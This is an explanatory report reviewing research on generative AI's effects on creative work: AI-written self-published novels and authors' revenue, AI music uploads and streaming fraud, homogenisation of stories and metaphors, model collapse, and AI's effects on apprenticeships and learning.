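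The drop is partly because the January and May figures measure different things. The January figure was a projection of where the market might settle, while the May figures compare all the books released in a year with only those that had no detected AI. But this difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop. An intermediate version, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), also considered a market with three times as many releases and estimated a gain of only about 10%.

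The 7.2% estimate depends on how similar readers find different books. If one thriller is nearly as good as another, an extra thriller adds little. Changing this assumption gives estimates for 2025 from 3% to 10%.

The calculation also could not have found a loss, because in this kind of model every additional book makes readers at least slightly better off. The model assumes they can ignore books they don't want without any effort. Real readers spend time sorting through poor travel guides and sometimes buy one by mistake. Goldberg and Lam's study of stock images used a model that includes buyers' searches and allows for congestion, where extra products make good ones harder to find. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate leaves out both, so it is evidence that any benefit is small, but not that there is one.

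It may also be too high because it assumes that none of the AI books would exist without AI. Some of the writers would have written a book anyway, perhaps a better one. But ratings don't measure a book's value to its writer. Someone who uses AI to finish a family history may be delighted with it even if only three relatives read it.

"Quality" here means popularity, so a difficult novel that influences other writers for decades would count as a failure in these data if few people read it in its first year. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge that commercial success and cultural importance differ, but they think the lack of improvement among the top titles suggests a limit to what AI can do for elite writing.

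### AI novels and authors' income

Readers can gain while authors lose. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a team including computer scientists and a copyright scholar matched 14,419 self-published novels to daily sales figures from a major publisher. The novels were released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. The team ran the full text of each novel through the AI detector Pangram and classed a book as substantially AI-written if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

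| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A substantially AI-written novel earned about half as much as one with no AI text. AI novels' share of copies sold rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures cover each book's pre-orders and first three months on sale.

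Some of these books sold very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut. By contrast, a writer calling herself Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. Selling so few copies of each novel can still be worthwhile if it takes a few hours to write instead of a year.

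No book in the sample included a statement on whether it contained AI text. Readers were willing to buy these novels, but the sales don't show whether they would have bought them knowing about the AI text. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an analysis found it to be largely AI-generated.

AI novels also reached the top of the rankings. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the novels in their sample within each genre, and by the end of the study 31% of new entrants to the top 25 were substantially AI-written. This is consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the top titles haven't become more popular, because an AI novel can take a human novel's place in the top 25 without attracting more readers than the human novel would have.

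### Whether AI caused the fall in revenue per book

Judge Chhabria predicted that dilution would hurt the typical romance or spy novel. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, novels earned about nine times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but about 19 times as many of them sold at least one copy. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half, which supports his prediction.

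This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore contains only new books, while the last also includes three years of older ones. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels are on sale, 13 times as many as at the start, but total revenue has grown only from $100,000 to $220,000. Revenue per book has fallen by more than 80%, even though no author has lost any income to competition.

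A better test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue from pre-orders and the first three months for novels released in 2023 and 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven, so the decline can't be due only to AI novels that hardly sell pulling down the average.

The exception was a group combining fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where novels with no AI text earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. AI spread latest and least in this group. This is evidence against blaming a general slump in self-publishing, but it is weak because fantasy may just have been in fashion. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, even though AI books were already multiplying.

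Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that human novels held 88% of the top-25 places where AI novels were rarest and 63% where AI novels were most common. This difference alone is not strong evidence that AI novels were more competitive where they were common, because they would take more of the top places just by making up more of the books on sale.

Human novels' lead over AI novels was about eight percentage points smaller in genres where most books are available through Kindle Unlimited, an Amazon subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so they may be more willing to take a chance on an AI novel. But genres differ in other ways too, and the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying.

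Detector mistakes could also create an apparent decline. Any AI novels the detector misses count as human and would pull down the human average as they became more common. Pangram misses only about 0.14% of AI text in its own tests, though it may do worse with text that authors have heavily edited. Even if a tenth of the supposedly human novels of 2025 were AI novels earning half as much, the average would fall by only about 5%.

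The choice of a 25% cut-off matters little. At every cut-off from 10% to 50%, AI novels have a smaller share of revenue than of titles.

AI competition is a plausible cause of the fall in revenue per book, but the study is observational and covers only one part of the market. Writers of self-published genre fiction are probably the most exposed, since their readers get through many similar books and anyone can publish one. The results are weak evidence about literary novels or history books from established publishers.

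### How authors can write as much and earn less

Reimers and Waldfogel find that AI hasn't displaced established authors. Those who were publishing before ChatGPT now release more books, and they still publish about as many without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues find that books without AI earn less. Both findings can be true, because Reimers and Waldfogel measured the number of books rather than earnings.

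For example, suppose 100 human novels earn $100,000 between them, or $1,000 each. AI novels then arrive, readers spend 10% more in total, and the AI novels take 20% of the new total. The human novels now share $88,000, or $880 each. If their authors keep writing at the same rate, there are just as many human novels as before, but each author earns 12% less.

Authors might keep writing because they enjoy it, or because they started their current books before the market changed. Falling income per book can even push them to publish more. A novelist who earns 20% less per book needs to sell 25% more books to earn the same income, and AI makes that easier. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, three-quarters of the writers who kept publishing AI novels after their first increased their monthly output.

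Human books held steady, while human images declined on Pixiv and the stock-image website. Readers often follow particular authors from book to book, while someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who took it. AI images also became good substitutes for human ones before AI novels did. If either explains the difference, authors may become less protected as AI novels improve.

The two studies conflict on one point. Reimers and Waldfogel find that the readership of human books held roughly steady through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread fall in human writers' earnings. The difference in coverage may explain the conflict, since their data include nonfiction and traditionally published books. Their method also reflects the typical book, while average revenue depends heavily on a few bestsellers. A slump among the bestselling self-published novelists could therefore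 lower average revenue without much affecting the readership of a typical book.

### AI music has many uploads and few listeners

Streaming services receive even more AI-generated work. Deezer, a French service, reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer newsroom). The share was about 44% in April (Michigan Public, 2026, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*). On Apple Music, fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

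Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a similar figure for July 2026, but that figure covers music that "used AI", which could include songs people wrote and performed with some help from AI.

People listen to very little fully AI-generated music. It accounts for less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music and 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually played by bots set up to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, streams by real people make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's total, close to Apple's figure.

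Fraudsters upload thousands of tracks so that their bots can spread plays across them and avoid attracting attention, so many of these uploads aren't meant for anyone to enjoy. In July, Deezer began deleting AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how much AI is adding to music, or how serious a competitor it is.

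Listening figures can understate AI music's appeal. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners have to search for them or come across them elsewhere. Comparing AI's share of new uploads with its share of all listening is also misleading, because all listening includes decades of older songs. For example, if songs uploaded this year got 5% of all listening and AI songs got 0.5%, AI would account for a tenth of listening to new music.

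Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) suggests that AI music reaches more people than one would expect from its share of streams. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of listeners in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many people have evidently saved an AI song without realising it, though one track in a library of hundreds isn't much.

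Most people can't tell AI music from human music by ear. In a survey the year before, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Random guessing should do better than that, so people apparently mistook AI songs for human ones. Poor sound is therefore unlikely to be the only reason AI music gets so few listens. More likely, new songs of any kind struggle to find an audience without a known performer or a recommendation. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasise how much AI music there is and how hard it is to spot.

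Dilution works more directly in music than in books. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all streams. If a service has $1 million to share out and a songwriter has 0.1% of the streams, she gets $1,000. If AI songs then take 0.5% of the total and the pool doesn't grow, she gets $995. If they take 3%, she gets $970. Fraudulent streams reduce her income just as real ones do, unless the service detects them and refuses to pay for them, as Deezer does.

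So far, AI has cost musicians far less in streaming royalties than it may have cost self-published novelists in sales. A study by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. People currently stream far too little AI music to cause a loss of that size. But composers also earn money from advertisements, games and background music, where clients can use an AI track instead of commissioning one, and streaming data won't show that loss.

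## Does AI make creative work more alike?

People who take ideas from a chatbot produce somewhat more similar work than people who come up with their own. The effect is small in most experiments, and AI seems to do little to reduce variety when people use it only to polish their own ideas. Work could also become more alike if AI systems work on each other's output with no person in between, or if developers train new models on material that older models made. Both reduce variety in closed tests, but those tests leave out the people who choose, reject and add to what machines produce.

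### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers compare stories using software called an embedding model, because thousands of stories make too many pairs to compare by hand. The model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

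A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, which measure how much a story is about the sea and how much it is about love. A shipwreck story might get (3, 1) and a romance (1, 3). Their cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers (3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths (√10 × √10 = 10), which gives 0.6. A second shipwreck story at (4, 1) would have a cosine of almost 1 with the first, even if one were a comedy and the other a tragedy, because neither number measures that difference.

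Real embeddings capture far more, but they can still miss things a reader would notice. Scores also vary with the embedding model and the length of the texts, so they are mainly useful for comparisons within a study. A score of 0.8 in one study and 0.5 in another may describe equally similar work.

### Stories and metaphors written with AI's help

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable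 they were, than stories by people who wrote alone.

The stories in both AI groups were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 points with up to five. These increases were about a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was about 8 points. The AI groups' stories were about 5% closer to the chatbot's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck to the starting point they were given. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most in ratings, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

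Later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 19 of them in *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* and found that AI made work more alike by about a third of a standard deviation on average. If you picked one AI-assisted work and one unassisted work at random, the assisted one would be more typical of its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. People's ideas also seemed to stay more alike after they stopped using AI, though only a few studies tested this. Most of the research covers text, and very little covers music.

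Whether AI makes creative work more alike depends a good deal on what people use it for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class or watching a terrible film. One group worked alone. A second group received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group thought of their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then offered ways to explain them. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group.

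| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain their own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When AI only helped people explain their metaphors, the explanations became more alike but the metaphors hardly changed, so this help narrowed people's style but not their ideas. Non-native speakers working alone wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers did. This difference almost disappeared when AI suggested the metaphors, but the test of whether it had really shrunk was inconclusive.

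Readers also rated the metaphors. AI suggestions increased the novelty of the weakest metaphors the most, and among non-native speakers the most novel ones did not measurably improve. This matters for cultural stagnation because a culture depends more on its best new ideas than on its average ones. But Dong and Yakura studied one-sentence metaphors for a bad film, and their result may not apply to work that takes months, such as a novel.

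### Do different models give different answers?

If writers converge only because most of them use ChatGPT, using a wider range of chatbots could solve the problem. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. In one test, the models and people listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a hammer. The models' answers were about as original as people's when judged one at a time. But when the researchers compared seven models, each from a different developer, the models' answers were more alike than people's. The average distance between two models' answers was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's (distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so higher means more varied).

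Some of that gap comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers, the distances were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, which is a gap half the original size. Using models from different companies doesn't seem to add much variety. In a version of the test with more objects, five models from Meta's Llama family were almost as different from each other as models from different companies.

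*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared different AI models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on messages from real chatbot users. Answers to the same request from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same one word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

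In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and tone, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. They therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues had taken from single models. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison implied.

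Counting metaphors gives a clearer picture than similarity scores. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models in Jiang and colleagues' data mentioned a river in 90% of their answers, and 15 newer models did so in about 80%. This may partly reflect human habit, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how often people today would answer the same question with a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot but gave up on the results because they suspected most of the answers came from chatbots.

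Their objection is much weaker against Wenger and Kenett and against Dong and Yakura, because both studies compared models with people. Dong and Yakura also asked three models to imitate each of their 644 writers, using details such as age, education and first language. The best model produced about three-quarters as much variety as the people who wrote without AI. Making the output more random helped only up to a point. One model continued to become more varied at the highest setting, but about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

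The models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

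Changes in answer length, which Patel and colleagues did not control for, could explain part of that fall. Wenger and Kenett found that a prompt that drew longer answers also made the models look more alike. The trend also doesn't establish Patel and colleagues' suggestion that the models are becoming less creative, because each model could be giving better answers even as the answers converge.

### Has published work become more alike?

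There is less evidence on published work, and it is mixed. Dolan reports that De Rooij and Biskjaer's review includes a few studies that compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common and found a small fall in variety. Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of other trends, such as the film industry's reliance on sequels.

The most detailed evidence comes from an online art-sharing platform. Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024) examined more than four million artworks and compared artists who adopted AI image generators with artists who did not. After artists adopted AI, the subjects of their pictures became less novel on average. Their most novel subjects became more novel, but this result was only marginally significant. Visual style became less novel, both on average and in their most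 novel work.

The artists nearly doubled their output in the first months. That increase alone may explain why peak novelty rose while the average fell, just as publishing more books can produce more good ones even if the average book is worse.

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu) found the same pattern in counts of new ideas. AI users contributed a larger number of novel works than similar artists who did not use AI, but a smaller share of their works were novel. At first, a small group of artists supplied most of the new ideas. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify, the new ideas came from a wider range of people, each contributing occasionally.

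Works can become more alike on average while the range of ideas grows. Suppose 100 human stories use 60 different plots, and AI then adds 200 stories that share ten plots, five of them new. Two stories picked at random are now more likely to have the same plot, but there are 65 plots instead of 60. The range of plots available to readers would shrink only if the AI stories drove out some of the human ones, or if readers could no longer find them. In the stock-image market that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI slightly increased the overall variety of images but reduced variety among those made without it.

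### When AI systems feed on each other's output

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when AI systems generate images in a loop without people. They gave a short prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A second system, LLaVA, described the resulting picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the prompt for the next picture. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The researchers used 100 very different starting prompts at each of seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

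One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed into people reading in a library, then a grand library, and finally a luxurious room with red furnishings. Most runs drifted in a similar way. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music" and sorted the 700 final images into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

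The number 12 is approximate, because the sorting method will divide any set of pictures into groups, and some of these groups are broad, such as one that covers both landscapes and animals. The drift also occurred with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning systems. How much the content changed from round to round depended far more on the captioning system than on the image generator. In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled on one generic subject and then switched to another several hundred rounds later. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze said that the main cause is probably the training data, which reflect "what we take pictures of".

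Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, takes the experiment as evidence about culture as a whole. He points out that the pictures became generic without any retraining, so homogenisation doesn't depend on models learning from AI-made data. Software now puts online material through similar chains by summarising, illustrating, ranking and rewriting it. He concludes that "cultural stagnation is no longer speculation" and that "it's already happening".

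The experiment can't support that conclusion because its closed loop left out human selection, which is part of how culture works. An illustrator who gets another lighthouse can throw it away, ask for something else or draw over it, and an audience can lose interest. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the lack of human feedback may be a key reason for the drift. They cite experiments in which people's drawings stayed more varied when they could respond to each other than when they only passed drawings down a chain.

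People in such chains also drift towards familiar stories and shapes. The study did not include a human chain doing the same task, so it doesn't show that AI loses variety faster than people would. Elgammal accepts that anyone who turns pictures into words and back will lose details, and that stagnation isn't inevitable.

He is more convincing when he says that people increasingly choose from options that AI offers instead of starting from nothing. They can only select from the variety in those options, so someone who is offered four lighthouses will end up with a lighthouse even if they pick the best one.

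### When models learn from AI-made work

Model collapse is slower than the image loop because it happens from one generation of models to the next. It affects rare things first. Suppose a model learns from 100 songs, one of which is a sea shanty. It then writes 100 songs, each with a 1% chance of being a shanty, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none is a shanty is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and later models would then have no shanties to learn from. If any shanties survive, they face a similar risk in the next round, and after ten rounds the chance that shanties have died out is more than 80%. For a style that started with 30 of the 100 songs, that chance is less than 1%.

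Real models do more than copy at random, but they show the same tendency. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites 2024 research in which repeatedly training models on AI-made data steadily made their output less varied.

The outcome is different if developers keep human work in the training data. Suppose each new model learns from the original 100 human songs as well as the latest 100 AI songs. The training data then always includes at least one shanty. Some rounds may still produce no shanties, but the style can always return in a later one. Developers who keep their old collections can therefore limit the damage even if the web fills up with AI-made material.

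It is harder to keep training AI models on new human work. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) warns that as people post more AI output online, other developers will collect it as training data. Many new ebooks already contain AI text, so developers who want recent human writing have to separate the two. Detection software can do this, at least for text that people have not edited heavily.

An archive would also preserve only the styles that existed when it was made, so it could keep shanties but couldn't supply new styles. Human work protects variety less if the people making it have all taken ideas from the same AI models, which is the danger Dai and colleagues describe in their economic model.

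### Can prompts or competition restore variety?

Better prompts make the models' answers somewhat more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold and original as possible and promised $200 for the highest score, the average distance between their answers rose from 0.46 to 0.58. That closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and "soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.49, so part of the gain may come from changing the standard instructions at all.

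Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would choose and then pick another. Among answers that fit a single idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% with the best rewordings. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Even when told to avoid the obvious choice, the models often agreed on the alternative. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models kept proposing similar solutions, most of them involving digital technology.

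Working in another language may also help keep writing varied. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the most varied metaphors in the AI groups came from non-native speakers who used the chatbot in their own language and had it translate the result. These writers chose which language to use, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to language.

Creators also have reasons to make distinctive work. Some illustrators on Pixiv moved away from subjects that AI users had taken up. Zhou and Lee found that AI-using artists who explored more novel subjects tended to receive more favourites per view, although those with unusual visual styles sometimes received fewer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that audiences reward at least some kinds of originality.

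In the writing experiments, readers generally gave higher average ratings to stories and metaphors that drew on AI's ideas, so each writer had a reason to use those ideas even though the collection as a whole became less varied. But each reader saw only six stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment and 24 metaphors in Dong and Yakura's, so readers had no chance to grow tired of an idea that thousands of other writers were using.

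## Will people still learn skills and share what they know?

People can learn a lot with AI's help, but they tend to learn less when it does the work for them. Most experiments involve only about an hour of learning, so it is too early to say whether whole professions are losing skill. There are clearer signs that people share less of what they know. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, activity fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

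### How routine work pays for training

Beginners in many fields learn by doing simple paid work. Junior programmers fix small bugs, trainee lawyers check contracts, and new illustrators draw greetings cards or pictures for local magazines. AI can now do much of this work. One half of the stagnation argument is that beginners who lose this work also lose the practice, so nobody will replace today's experts when they retire.

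Even without AI, firms have a reason not to train people, because a rival can hire them away afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, named after the economist Gary Becker, explains that employers usually get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it recovers the cost of training her before she leaves.

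Suppose a junior costs a firm $60,000 a year in pay and $20,000 in seniors' time, and does routine work worth $80,000. Training her costs the firm nothing overall. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, hiring her costs the firm $70,000 a year more than using AI. The firm might still pay that to have a good senior in five years. But a rival that has saved the money can offer her a higher salary once she is trained. Each firm therefore does better by leaving the training to others, and if they all do, they will all be short of seniors later.

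The junior can't easily solve the problem by accepting less pay. Her work is now worth $10,000 and takes up $20,000 of seniors' time, so she would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year to work there. Few beginners could afford that, and banks are reluctant to lend them the money because a skill can't be repossessed.

Freelance illustrators have no employer to train them. They get better by making the pictures their clients buy. A client who switches to an image generator has no reason to consider how future illustrators will learn, so this training can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it.

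There is good evidence that beginners learn from experienced colleagues. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a study of a large US company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced ones, and later wrote better code. There is also evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners, including the 19% gap in employment between young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. But a shortage of senior workers would take years to appear, because someone who missed out on a first job in 2024 would not be senior yet even if they had been hired.

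### When is it still worth training a junior?

Juniors may start on harder work. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo use an economic model to work out when that would be enough to save apprenticeships. In their model, AI raises how much a junior must know before she is more useful than the software. It can also raise how much she can produce once fully trained, because experts get more done with AI.

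According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an apprenticeship in the model is guaranteed to be worthwhile if the ratio of the ceiling to the floor is greater than e, about 2.72. For example, suppose a junior who is only just better than AI produces $50,000 of work a year (the floor) and a fully trained colleague produces $150,000 (the ceiling). The ratio is 3, so training is worthwhile. If better AI raises these figures to $80,000 and $200,000, both workers produce more but the ratio falls to 2.5, so training might still be worthwhile but is no longer guaranteed to be.

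Starting juniors on harder work also has a drawback for the employer. A junior lawyer who skips the paperwork finishes her training sooner, so the partners have less time to profit from her work before she can demand full pay. Juniors will therefore move up only if AI raises the value of experts fast enough to offset this loss. Nobody has measured the ratio of an expert's value to that of the software alone across professions, and it probably varies a lot. It may be high for surgeons but not for writers of product descriptions.

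Juniors also need to be capable of the harder work. In spring 2023 Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT, which let researchers study how 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub worked without it. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without the chatbot, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Chatbots made many more mistakes then, and beginners may have struggled to spot them. The result conflicts with the Copilot trial, in which less experienced programmers gained most, so whether AI helps beginners do harder work seems to depend on the tool and the task.

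### How progress can slow even if juniors keep their jobs

Ide's model raises a less obvious problem. An expert runs each project, and the novices who work on it learn to be as good as that expert. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices. If each project needs four novices, the 25 best experts train the whole next generation. If AI then does a quarter of the novices' tasks, each project needs only three, and the eight next-best experts can also run projects and train novices.

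Output rises immediately because more experts are producing and machines do routine tasks better. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from weaker experts and will be weaker teachers themselves.

The size of the effect depends on how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. Suppose experts' skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, and a lower exponent θ means they are further ahead. If each working expert trains n novices, only the top 1/n of experts are needed, and skill grows by a factor of n^(1/θ) per generation. If θ is 4, skill grows by 41% per generation when n is 4, but by 32% when n is 3.

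AI could also speed up skill growth. If it saves experts enough time for each to run two projects with three novices on each, n rises to 6 and skill grows by 57% per generation. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the slowdown better, but that evidence shows only that fewer juniors are getting jobs in exposed occupations. The evidence that juniors are also ending up with weaker mentors is mostly anecdotal, such as reports of graduates settling for smaller firms.

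In the basic model, novices learn only from the expert they work for. This simplification is reasonable for skills such as judging which clients to trust, but much less so for skills people can practise alone. If AI can teach some of what the best experts know, it matters less which novices work for them.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the experiment closest to learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

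The AI group scored about 50% and the group without AI about 65%. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

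Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
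| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did as well as those without AI and took no longer than the AI group as a whole. But these groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the study is better evidence about picking up a new tool than about learning to program. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the study doesn't settle whether a quiz taken right after the task predicts lasting skill. But the company sells AI for programming, so it had little to gain from this result. Coding agents may have made the problem worse, since they need fewer instructions and leave the programmer with less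 to think about.

### Students who get answers and students who get explanations

The design of an AI tool can make a large difference to how much students learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided this harm. However, it did not lead to clearly better exam results, which shows that performance with AI can be a poor measure of what someone has learned.

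Using AI briefly can also affect how well adults do without it afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions, the better of which covered 585 people. Those who had used GPT-5 for 11 problems then solved, on average, 71% of three final problems without it, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap was much larger in an earlier version, 57% against 74%, but the researchers probably exaggerated it by the way they excluded weak participants.

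People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved only 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. This gap may reflect differences between the people rather than harm from asking for answers. People who had access to AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them more than not having it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who asked for hints. People were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so some may have stopped trying when they could no longer get answers from the AI.

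AI can help people learn too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. They were tested immediately afterwards without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay task scored 63%, compared with 56% for the rest. About three-quarters of that advantage remained a week later.

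The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. Many used it mainly to explain ideas, and their gains lasted. Students who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had AI. The tests had only five multiple-choice questions each, so they are better evidence of remembering a subject than of learning a craft. Stronger students tended to gain more, which could widen the gap between people already likely to succeed and everyone else.

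These results are consistent with each other if people learn from the effort of working things out, and AI helps or harms learning depending on whether it removes that effort. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the experiments and reaches a similar view, but points out that they assigned tools and let people use them as they liked, so none randomly assigned how much thinking people did for themselves.

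### What happens over months and years
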